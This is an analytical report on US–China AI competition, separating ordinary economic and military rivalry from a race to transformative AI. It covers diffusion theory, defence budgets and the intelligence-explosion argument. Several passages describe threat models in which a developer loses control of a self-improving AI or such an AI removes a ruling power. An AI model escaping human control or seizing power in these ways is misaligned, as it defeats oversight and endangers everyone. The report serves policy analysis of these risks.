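# AI Competition Between States: Ordinary Rivalry and the Race to Transformative AI

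## What people mean by an AI race

The "AI race" usually means the competition to lead in artificial intelligence (AI), above all between the United States and China and their AI companies. The phrase covers two contests. In conventional AI rivalry, states compete for economic and military advantage. AI is a useful technology in this contest, much as electricity was, and no single achievement decides the winner. The race to transformative AI is a competition to be first to build AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The winner of that race might dominate every rival, but it might also lose control of the AI it had built, which would leave everyone worse off.

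American policy in November 2026 is hard to follow without this distinction. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on foreign access to advanced AI chips, as CBS News reported in *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Three days later President Donald Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. The Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called on the two countries to guard together against the safety risks of AI and to keep it under human control. Washington seemed that week to see AI both as a prize, which gives a government little reason to discuss safety with its main rival, and as a danger to everyone, which gives it little reason to hurry.

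CNBC asked the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, how the country could limit military AI together with China and still win the race (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). He replied that the issue had "two very different" components. The United States "must stay ahead" in the race, he said, while an understanding that humans should take part in any major military decision had nothing to do with competition. This division is odd because military use of AI is a standard part of conventional rivalry, yet Bessent treated it as a matter for restraint and treated the building of ever more capable models, from which any loss of control would come, as the race. He had drawn the line less clearly ten days earlier, when he told an audience in New York that the two countries also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay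 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Frudd also quotes Trump, who told reporters after the summit that "whoever wins SI wins", using the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence", a remark that could apply to either ordinary rivalry or the race to transformative AI.

### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would be at least comparable to those of the industrial revolution. The definition leaves open how the system works and how closely it resembles a human mind. A collection of specialised systems would qualify if it automated most of science, but a brilliant general system that hardly anyone used would not, at least for a while. The definition suits a discussion of states because they care about effects. However, people may be unable to tell that AI has become transformative until long afterwards, much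 as historians still disagree about when the industrial revolution began.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, but definitions differ. A fairly demanding one is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Beyond MAD?*, an article in a journal of the International Telecommunication Union (a United Nations agency), stressed that an AGI is "truly general" and works outside any one domain of tasks. Euronews (2024) described AGI as AI that matches or surpasses human cognitive capabilities. OODA Loop's *China's AI balancing act*, a short news brief, says that no single definition exists and that people broadly take the term to mean AI that can outsmart humans. These last three descriptions set different thresholds, since a system could be general but mediocre, or could match people at most things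 without outsmarting them. The OODA Loop brief also contrasts a forecast by Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, that AGI could arrive by 2025 with the view of many others that it was still very far away. That gap reflects disagreement about the technology and surely also about the meaning of the term. This is a practical problem for anyone who speaks of racing to AGI, because the definition determines where the race ends.

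Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every cognitive field. People disagree less about this definition than about how AI would get there. The path usually proposed is an intelligence explosion, in which progress becomes rapid and self-reinforcing once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy described an AGI that improves itself repeatedly until it exceeds human intelligence "to an unpredictable extent", and they reported that most AI researchers at the time were unsure whether AGI would arrive at all or would lead to anything of the kind. If an explosion happens, a small lead at the moment of AGI could grow until nobody can close it; otherwise, rivals can copy AGI as they do other technologies.

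The Trump administration has since made the vocabulary more confusing. In September 2026 the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two-word term means AI in general. When the Commerce Department announced its November chip rule, for example, it called the United States the global leader in "super intelligence technology", which can only refer to existing technology. Some press reports print the term as one word, so a reader could easily mistake the US–China dialogue on "superintelligence" for a negotiation about machines that surpass humanity. Trump himself has played on the ambiguity. Announcing "joint guardrails" with Xi after the Shenzhen meeting, he said the technology "may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting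 with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### How the phrase spread

Talk of an AI race between the United States and China took hold after July 2017, when China's State Council, its cabinet, published a national plan for AI. Two months earlier AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had beaten Ke Jie, the Chinese player who was then the world's best at the board game Go. The South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* describes the plan as a programme to overtake the United States by 2030 and notes that others had called it a "Sputnik moment" for Washington, after the 1957 Soviet launch that pushed the Americans to spend heavily on missiles and space. The Sputnik comparison comes from ordinary great-power rivalry. But the article also describes Beijing as competing to win at the risk of "unleashing a power it cannot control", which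 is the language of the race to transformative AI, and it does not distinguish between the two kinds of competition.

That looseness lasted for years. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, observes that most talk of an AI race left it unclear whether the stake was total world domination or "just another economic competition". In 2020, a report for the House Armed Services Committee urged the United States to win "the AI race" with China, and company heads were soon citing China as a reason for lighter regulation. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a related shift among specialists. People concerned with AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its builders intend, had popularised the idea that governments could control AI through compute, the processing power it needs, which comes mostly from specialised chips. In 2021 and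 2022 they worried about anyone misusing advanced AI. Their worry then narrowed to China, and the idea of controlling compute became an instrument of rivalry between states.

Mateusz dates the change to 2024, when two widely read essays, *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that the United States or a coalition of democracies should reach very powerful AI first and use the resulting superiority to shape the world. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, with AGI rather than market share as its goal.

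### Early attempts to draw the line

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy had separated the two contests well before that, in 2018. They wrote that arms races could happen both in "narrow" AI, meaning systems for particular kinds of task, and in AGI. They expected the narrow race to consist mainly of military programmes for autonomous weapons and the software that controls them, and the AGI race to consist of rival programmes to build the first AGI.

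They thought the AGI race more dangerous even if humans kept control of the AGI. Their title refers to mutually assured destruction, or MAD, the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power attacks because both would be destroyed. They argued that an AGI would give its owner options that nuclear deterrence does not cover. It might work out how to ruin a rival's economy, or write code that disables power grids and communications, and it would strengthen its owner in negotiations long before any fighting began. If humans lost control, the danger would extend to all of humanity. They allowed for one better outcome, in which a state used an AGI purely as an adviser and wanted to solve problems of global coordination, but they did not expect it given the nationalist politics of the time.

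The article is also an early discussion of who would take part in such a race. States would want an AGI for strategic advantage. Companies were already racing for commercial reasons, and some would be tempted to compromise on safety to finish first. Rogue individuals or groups might build one with no precautions, though the article concedes that they might lack the resources. It proposes, among other things, that a special United Nations agency build the world's first and only AGI, modelled on the International Space Station, where former rivals in the space race came to cooperate. All this rests on historical analogy and conjecture about a technology that the article itself places in "the realm of speculative fiction". Its account of the narrow race is also too limited for this report, since it concentrates on weapons and says little about economic competition between states.

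In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the narrative of an AI race from an actual race. They saw some basis for the narrative, since research groups in industry were competing for a small pool of talent and China had announced ambitious goals. But they considered the dangers of both the narrative and the competition itself, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict, and looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

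The Cold War offers a reason to take the narrative of an AI race seriously, even if it is mistaken. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in ballistic missiles. The Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* recalls that the United States in fact led, but that the perception of a "missile gap" helped to drive a destabilising build-up. The article sees the same logic in American fears of an "AI gap" with China. American intelligence eventually settled the missile argument by counting Soviet missiles, but there is no agreed way to count AI. A mistaken story about ordinary AI rivalry or a race to transformative AI could therefore last longer than the missile gap did, and it would become true if the other side believed it and responded.

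The best-known label for the race to transformative AI, "suicide race", came in 2024 from Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Four years after the House report spoke of winning, he argued that the geopolitical race to AGI "is just a suicide race", and Euronews printed similar words that November. When the congressional commission published its recommendation, Tegmark (2024) replied in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* that following it would mean joining such a race. In the game-theoretic form of the argument, which Mateusz quotes, the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, while in a suicide race both sides "lose massively if either one crosses the finish line".

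The whole argument depends on the premise that whoever gets AGI first will lose control of it, which Tegmark stated on the opening night of the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. Somebody who thinks a careful developer could probably keep control will see a dangerous race with a real prize, and will object that the label "suicide race" assumes what it ought to prove. Tegmark was more hopeful than the label suggests. Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI* (2024) reports his belief that the two governments would impose safety standards. If he is right about control, they would have a reason to do so, because a ruling party gains nothing from building a machine that removes it from power. The OODA Loop brief, which summarises an interview he gave to CNBC, makes this point about China, where AI smarter than humans could weaken the Communist Party's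 hold on the country.

### The two contests side by side

The table sets out the differences. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014 and defined it as enough superiority to achieve "complete world domination".

| | Conventional AI rivalry | Race to transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
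| The prize | Higher productivity, larger markets, stronger armed forces | A decisive strategic advantage |
| Finish line | None | The first system powerful enough to confer that advantage, if such a system is possible |
| How long a lead lasts | Until rivals copy, buy or overtake | Perhaps permanently, if AI speeds up its own improvement |
| Cost of second place | Lost income and influence, with a chance to recover | Perhaps subjection to the winner |
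| Can all sides lose? | Yes, through war, accidents or waste | Yes, and also through one side's success, if it loses control |
| The runners | States, with their industries and armed forces | A few leading companies, with states behind them or in their place |

These are ideal types that no real case fits exactly, and some of the rows are firmer than others. On the row about whether all sides can lose, conventional arms races can also leave everybody worse off, as the history of nuclear weapons shows. But nuclear powers face disaster if they fight or if something goes wrong between them, whereas loss of control over AI could follow from one state developing transformative AI first, even if all sides remain at peace.

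It is less clear whether AI competition has a finish line. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an article from the research firm Rhodium Group, says that neither governments nor private industry has a clear vision of what "winning" would look like. This may mean that they are engaged in ordinary rivalry and only call it a race. It may also mean, much worse, that there is a finish line nobody will recognise in advance.

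Some authors reject the table's division. Some of them see a single contest, because the same chips, engineers and models serve a bank, an air force and a laboratory that hopes to build superintelligence, and a government cannot support one use without helping the others. Others think the right-hand column describes something that won't happen, because no AI will give its owner that kind of power. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers that Perry World House produced with the RAND research institute, examines a related question, whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. If it would mainly spread those capabilities, being first is worth much less than advocates of racing suppose.

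Mateusz also doubts that the United States could win a decisive advantage over China in any useful span of time, and points out that it could not impose its will in Vietnam or Afghanistan despite being far stronger. But he adds that someone can share this doubt and still be seriously alarmed about AI. A system might be able to destabilise civilisation, or take it over, and still be useless for putting one country reliably on top. In that case the top row of the right-hand column would be wrong, but the row about everyone losing would still be right.

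## How states compete over AI as an economic and military technology

In conventional AI rivalry, a state gains from AI only when people put it to work. To build models, a country's companies need inputs, mainly computing power, electricity and skilled people. Other firms then adopt the models. If adoption goes well, those firms produce more with the same resources, or cut their costs and sell more abroad. The extra income pays for the next round of inputs and for armed forces. People disagree about whether the United States or China is ahead largely because a country can lead at one step and lag at the next.

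### From inputs to exports

American companies raise most of their AI funding privately and choose where to build data centres, subject to local permits. The Chinese state does more of the organising, as American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes. The state expects provinces to match money from a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion). Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme sends computing work from the crowded coast to western provinces with cheap power and land. Cities give companies compute vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 per cent of the cost of renting computing power to train a model. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou, home of the AI company DeepSeek, has offered up to $1.1 million. Cities outbid one another because local officials win promotion through visible results in the industries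 Beijing favours.

Electricity is probably China's clearest advantage. China generated 31.7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2023, more than double the American output, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS. The United States leads in advanced chips, and restricts their export. It also leads in cloud computing, the renting of computing power over the internet. Google, Microsoft and Amazon together hold more than half of the world's cloud market.

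Talent is harder to compare. Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience of China, says in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the country produces about half of the world's AI researchers. CEPA, another Washington research institute, says the American private sector has twice as many AI researchers. Both claims could be true, since people can train in one country and work in another.

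Some companies sell access to their models over the internet and keep the models private, while others publish open models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. Most Chinese models are open, and according to Graylin, recent ones cost about a tenth as much to use as their leading American competitors. An open model can raise economic output in a country that did not build it. The American lodging company Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen model in its customer service, and CSIS points out that American success at adopting AI therefore depends partly on Chinese models.

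China's most explicit AI policy targets are also for adoption. The government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 calls for 70 per cent "deep integration" of AI with six key areas by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. According to American Affairs, a manufacturing plan issued in January 2026 aims for a thousand industrial AI agents (programs that carry out work with little supervision) by 2027. The US government has set no comparable targets and leaves adoption to the firms.

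A country can export access to AI models or goods that firms make with them. Graylin reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, earns roughly 70 per cent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad. Factories that use AI to cut costs can also sell ordinary goods more cheaply, which is surely the larger gain for a manufacturing country. However, a bigger market share does not guarantee more income. CSIS notes that profits in China's electric-vehicle industry fell by a third between 2017 and 2024 as firms competed for government support.

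### Ding's case for diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding made the best-known argument for putting adoption ahead of invention in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. The book is about general-purpose technologies, which can transform many industries, as electricity did. Ding told The Wire China that such technologies keep improving, have many uses, and deliver their full benefit only once other technologies and industries have adapted to them. Because this adaptation takes time, the gains come late. Electric lighting arrived early, but the largest productivity gains came much later, from electrifying factories.

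Ding argues that the advantage from a general-purpose technology goes to the country that spreads it most widely through its economy, a process called diffusion. He argues against leading-sector theory in international relations, which holds that a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry. The country exports the product at monopoly prices until others learn to make it, and reinvests the profits. Ding thinks this theory may describe a new medicine well enough. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review published by the International Monetary Fund, treats the claim about diffusion as central to Ding's book.

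Ding tests the two theories against three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first, between about 1760 and 1840, because cheap iron and a large class of practical engineers allowed machinery to spread through many trades. Between 1870 and 1914, Germany and Britain were ahead of the United States in chemical innovation. But American firms adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts in industries such as firearms, sewing machines and bicycles, and the United States became the leading economy.

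The third case is Japan, which in the 1980s dominated consumer electronics and important semiconductor components. Leading-sector theory implies that it should have overtaken the United States. It did not, which Ding attributes to Japanese firms being much slower to adopt computers, partly because the country trained too few software engineers.

Ding therefore looks more at how many competent engineers a country can train than at its few best scientists. By one of his measures, 159 American universities had at least one researcher who had published at an established AI conference, compared with 29 in China. When he sorted the indicators in international technology indexes by whether they reflect innovation or diffusion, China ranked around the top ten in the world for innovation and nearer fortieth for diffusion. This goes against the common view that the United States is better at inventing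 technology and China at deploying it. Ding grants that China has adopted some technologies very quickly, such as high-speed rail and mobile payments, but says productivity depends more on whether businesses adopt unglamorous tools like industrial software.

A simple calculation shows how wider adoption can raise productivity more than better models do. In this example, the productivity gain is the share of tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the cost saving on those tasks, multiplied by the share of the economy that has adopted AI. The figures below are invented.

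| | Leader in models | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 20% | 20% |
| Cost saving on those tasks | 30% | 25% |
| Adoption | 20% | 40% |
| Productivity gain | 1.2% | 2.0% |

The follower saves less on each task but gains more overall. At 20 per cent adoption, the leader would need a cost saving of 50 per cent to match the follower. But if the leader's better models could do more kinds of work, affecting 40 per cent of tasks instead of 20, its gain would be 2.4 per cent, and it would be ahead despite its slower adoption. The case for diffusion therefore depends on the best and second-best models being able to do roughly the same jobs, which is plausible for customer service but less so for scientific research.

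### Objections to the theory

Ding's critics mostly accept that earlier writers paid too little attention to diffusion, but they question how much his theory reveals about the present. In the review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner objected that people can identify a general-purpose technology with confidence only in retrospect, and that few politicians will have any reason to pursue benefits that take decades to appear. Ding answered that researchers can spot likely candidates early by measuring how widely a technology appears in patents from other fields. He conceded more on the politics, but said that leaders could at least use his theory to avoid mistakes, such as turning away Chinese students who would enlarge America's pool of AI engineers.

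Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked which institutions produce good diffusion, and wanted them identified in advance rather than inferred from a country's later success. Ding admitted that he had not specified them. Wei and Solingen also asked whether AI might be an exception, because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own spread. If an AI system could install itself in a firm and train the staff, the broad base of engineers that Ding emphasizes would be much less important.

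David Kang explained the Japanese case more simply, arguing that Japan was too small to overtake the United States. China has four times the American population, so it could match America's total output with a quarter of America's income per head. Ding replied that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large population also costs a state a great deal in welfare and domestic security. He pointed out that Japan's GDP had reached 71 per cent of America's in the early 1990s, compared with about 65 per cent for China in 2025. This shows that Japan was a serious challenger, but it does not refute Kang's point that China has greater potential.

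### AI in armed forces

Military AI also depends on adoption, because AI is not itself a weapon. Scharre, an American defence analyst, compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). In intelligence work, software can search satellite images and intercepted messages far faster than analysts can. In targeting, it combines reports from many sensors and suggests what to strike. It can also help cyber units find weaknesses in an enemy's software or their own. According to a summary of his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption in cyber operations, because they take place inside computers and avoid the logistics that slow physical warfare.

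AI also allows weapons to act with less human direction. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions faster than it had anticipated when it wrote its rules on autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, agreed that the rules needed updating (The Cipher Brief, *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*).

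Armed forces are slow to adopt new models, which limits the value of a lead in building them. Graylin says the Pentagon can take more than a year to certify a model for its most sensitive work. He cites reports that American planners used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was then 20 months old, to prepare recent operations against Iran. If those reports are right, a lead of a few months at the frontier made little difference to that campaign. Graylin also believes Chinese agencies face fewer delays, though he offers less evidence.

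### Whether this is an arms race

Scharre took his definition of an arms race from the political scientist Michael Wallace, writing in 1979. Under this definition, two or more countries must increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than domestic causes. The countries must also be roughly comparable in capability and have closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal spending growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25 per cent.

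Scharre accepted that the United States and China were comparable rivals but argued that they spent too little on military AI for their competition to count as an arms race. An outside estimate put American military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, he still put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent and called the contest an "adoption competition".

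In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion for the 2027 fiscal year, 42 per cent more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request included $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, DAWG, up from $225.9 million. That is about 3.6 per cent of the total, five times the share that Scharre cited for AI in 2020. The comparison is rough, because a Pentagon official quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) described a nearly identical sum as money for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", and much of that would buy hardware. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a separate Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

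The requested growth of 42 per cent would easily pass Wallace's test, but it depends on Congress approving the money. The Pentagon wanted $350 billion of the total through reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget measures. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* counts DAWG's money as part of that sum. In Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*, Michael conceded that without the reconciliation money the department would buy less and move more slowly. If Congress refused the $350 billion, the remaining $1.15 trillion would represent growth of about 9 per cent over the previous year, without adjusting for inflation, and would fall below Wallace's threshold.

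The record sums also look smaller relative to the size of the American economy. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the committee's recommended defence budget at 3.22 per cent of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

Scharre's spending argument is therefore weaker than it was in 2021, though American figures alone are not enough to refute it. Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth on both sides, driven by their rivalry, and American officials cite the wars in Ukraine and Iran as well as China to justify the new spending. It is also somewhat unclear what to count, because Wallace measured total military spending, while Scharre looked at AI's share of it. That share is still small, even though the budget for autonomous weapons could grow more than two-hundredfold in a year.

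Scharre considered the competition unsafe even without an arms race. He saw it as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. If one side automates its decisions to act faster, the other may feel forced to do the same, until fighting moves too quickly for leaders to control. Stock markets have had "flash crashes" for similar reasons, but a regulator can halt trading, and nobody has that authority over states at war.

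Haste can also cut testing short. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under pressure to stay on schedule, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

### The score so far

CEPA warns that there are so many statistics on AI, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that a careful selection can support almost any story. For example, estimates of how far Chinese models trail the best American ones range from two months to twelve. *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, an October 2025 column by Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, who guessed three to six months. Graylin wrote in 2026 that the gap had shrunk from more than a year to two or three months, and an opinion piece in The Cipher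 Brief repeats his figure, but neither gives a measurement. Michael told the Senate in May 2026 that the American lead was six to twelve months and that it had grown by a few months in the latest government evaluation.

These people may be describing different gaps. One measure of a lag is how long a follower takes to reproduce a particular advance. Arbel and Tokson recount that OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and that DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. A government evaluation compares models across many tests, and a follower can match the leader on some while trailing badly on others. Froman cites one from 2025 in which the best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every test, by 20 per cent in software engineering. Popularity is a separate measure. Graylin notes that in April 2026 four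 of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese, but he attributes their popularity largely to low prices and openness.

Copying complicates all of these measures. One form of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies, run through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A company that relies on copying can stay close behind the leader but will struggle to overtake it. Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's progress, because researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers.

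The evidence on adoption is just as mixed. The survey figures below and the number of robots in use come from CSIS, and the installation figures come from Froman.

| Measure | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS and Coleman Parkes) | July 2024 | 83% | 65% |
| AI use in surveyed organisations (McKinsey) | March 2025 | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
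| Working-age people using AI (Microsoft) | November 2025 | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Factory robots in operation | 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |
| Factory robots installed during the year | 2024 | about 295,000 | about 34,000 |

The surveys covered different people and questions, so their results, which put China ahead, then level, then behind, do not show a trend. In surveys of organisations, an organisation counts as a user if a few of its staff have tried a chatbot, whereas Microsoft's survey counts individuals. Americans are more likely to use AI, but CSIS estimates that China has about 150 million working-age users and the United States 58 million. The share matters more for productivity, but the total may matter more to a company that learns from its users' data. The newest of these surveys is also a year old, which is a long time when adoption is rapid.

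China's lead in robots is much larger and harder to dispute, but it is less informative about AI than it may appear, because a robot can repeat the same weld without using AI. Froman expects Chinese AI applications to power or improve these machines, which would turn a lead in automation into a lead in AI. He also cites a Chinese government estimate that over 60 per cent of large manufacturers would have adopted some form of AI by the end of 2025. Victor Seow, a historian who took part in the roundtable on Ding's book, gives a reason for caution by asking who decides what counts as successful adoption. In China, the officials who report adoption often benefit from a high number.

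### What the loser keeps

The country that comes second still gains. In the calculation above, the less successful economy became 1.2 per cent more productive. It fell behind only its rival, and it could catch up by persuading more firms to use the technology it already had. Arbel and Tokson conclude that an American lead in AI is worth having but is the same kind of advantage as a lead in any other globally competitive industry. Knowledge about AI spreads through published papers, researchers who change jobs, and the products themselves. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where success depends on industrial capacity and on skills that are hard to write down.

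Coming second in economic competition can have mild consequences, as it did for Japan. Kang reports that Japan's economy grew by less than 1 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019, and he describes a country that seems comfortable with its position. Countries that missed the first industrial revolution fared far worse. According to Scharre, China's share of world manufacturing output fell from roughly a third in 1790 to 6 per cent in 1900, while Europe's rose from about a quarter to 62 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. A country that adopts AI too slowly could therefore lose a great deal, and for generations. But China eventually industrialised with technologies that others had invented, and it is now the main rival of the country that leads in AI.

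## What the first to build transformative AI might gain, and how all sides could lose

China had the chance to recover after the first industrial revolution. Those who favour racing to transformative AI argue that a country in second place might never get that chance. Their argument has four steps: AI takes over the work of AI research, each advance speeds up the next, a lead of a few months becomes equivalent to one of many years, and the leader uses it to gain military dominance. Someone who gives each step a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, should give all four together only about a 24 per cent chance, which is still high when world domination is at stake.

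Aschenbrenner gave the clearest statement of the argument in June 2024, in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* covers the speed of progress, and *The Free World Must Prevail* its military consequences.

### Automating AI research

The process could start once AI can do AI research, even if it cannot do every other job. Most AI research happens on computers. A researcher reads papers, thinks of an idea, writes code to test it, interprets the result and starts again. Aschenbrenner thought AI might match the best human researchers by the end of 2027. A company could then run many copies of its automated researcher at once. Leading AI companies had a few hundred researchers each when he wrote. He estimated that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and that each copy might soon work at ten or even a hundred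 times human speed. Kannegieter (2024) objected in Lawfare, an online journal on law and national security, that such claims that AGI was imminent rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

Partial automation would help much less than full automation. Suppose AI does 70 per cent of the work instantly, while people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then goes only 3.3 times as fast, because the human part still takes 30 per cent of the original time. For research to go ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90 per cent of the work. Aschenbrenner accepts this point and expects the hardest parts of a researcher's job to delay full automation by a couple of years. He expects the tenfold acceleration by 2028.

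In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If Claude had done that share instantly and alone, research would have been about 1.35 times as fast, because people would have had only 74 per cent of the work left to do. The true effect could be smaller, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and as a company that sells AI, it has an interest in a high number. The rise is steep, but it covers only six months and may have begun with the tasks that were easiest to hand over.

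Chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress. Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, reprinted the statement in his newsletter.

### Whether progress would feed on itself

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up research by more than enough to offset the extra work needed to find the next one. For example, suppose the first improvement takes 12 months, each improvement doubles the speed of research, and each takes 1.5 times as much work to find as the last. The second then takes 9 months and the third just under 7. If this pattern continued indefinitely, any number of improvements would fit within 48 months. But if each improvement took three times as much work as the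 last, the second would take 18 months and the third 27, so progress would slow down even though research kept getting faster.

Aschenbrenner believes the evidence favours acceleration. By his estimate, better algorithms were making AI about three times more efficient every year, or about 100,000 times more efficient over a decade. He compares a gain of that size to the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4, OpenAI models released four years apart, and thinks automated researchers could probably achieve it in a year or less. He considers this estimate conservative because it assumes that about a million times the research effort would make progress only ten times faster.

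However, researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and automating research would not add any chips. Millions of automated researchers might spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. Aschenbrenner calls this the most important bottleneck, but argues that they would use the same chips at least ten times as well. They could run many small tests, make fewer mistakes and predict which experiments were worth running. Colleagues told him that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. His tenfold figure is at the top of their range, although he expects automated researchers to have further advantages.

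He also reports a counterargument from his friend James Bradbury, which he calls perhaps the most compelling he has heard. If more research effort speeds up progress so much, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning should contribute more to progress at the leading companies than they do. One likely reason they contribute so little is that they have plenty of ideas but few chips, which suggests that the supply of chips limits progress.

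The evidence from 2026 supports the sceptics so far. Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September, judged that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. But this is limited evidence about the future, because the effect of automation grows sharply as AI's share of the work nears 100 per cent. In the calculation above, raising that share from 26 to 50 per cent increases the speed of research from 1.35 to 2 times the original rate, while raising it from 90 to 95 per cent increases it from 10 to 20 times. If AI proves able to do the last parts of the work, a loop that is weak today could become strong with little warning.

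Experts disagree about whether advanced AI would greatly speed up technological progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, as saying that most people there thought an intelligence explosion "overblown and unlikely to happen".

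### How a lead of months could become a lead of years

If one country's AI research became ten times as fast, a rival six months behind would lag by what used to be five years of progress. The gap between American and Chinese models, which current estimates put at two to twelve months, would equal 20 months to ten years of progress at the old pace. Aschenbrenner thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of only months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

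But the rival is still only six months behind on the calendar. If it can accelerate in the same way, it will have in six months what the leader has today, and it will catch up once the leader's progress slows. An intelligence explosion would therefore give the leader great but temporary superiority, unless the leader used that period to stop its rival or to build an industrial advantage that the rival could not match later.

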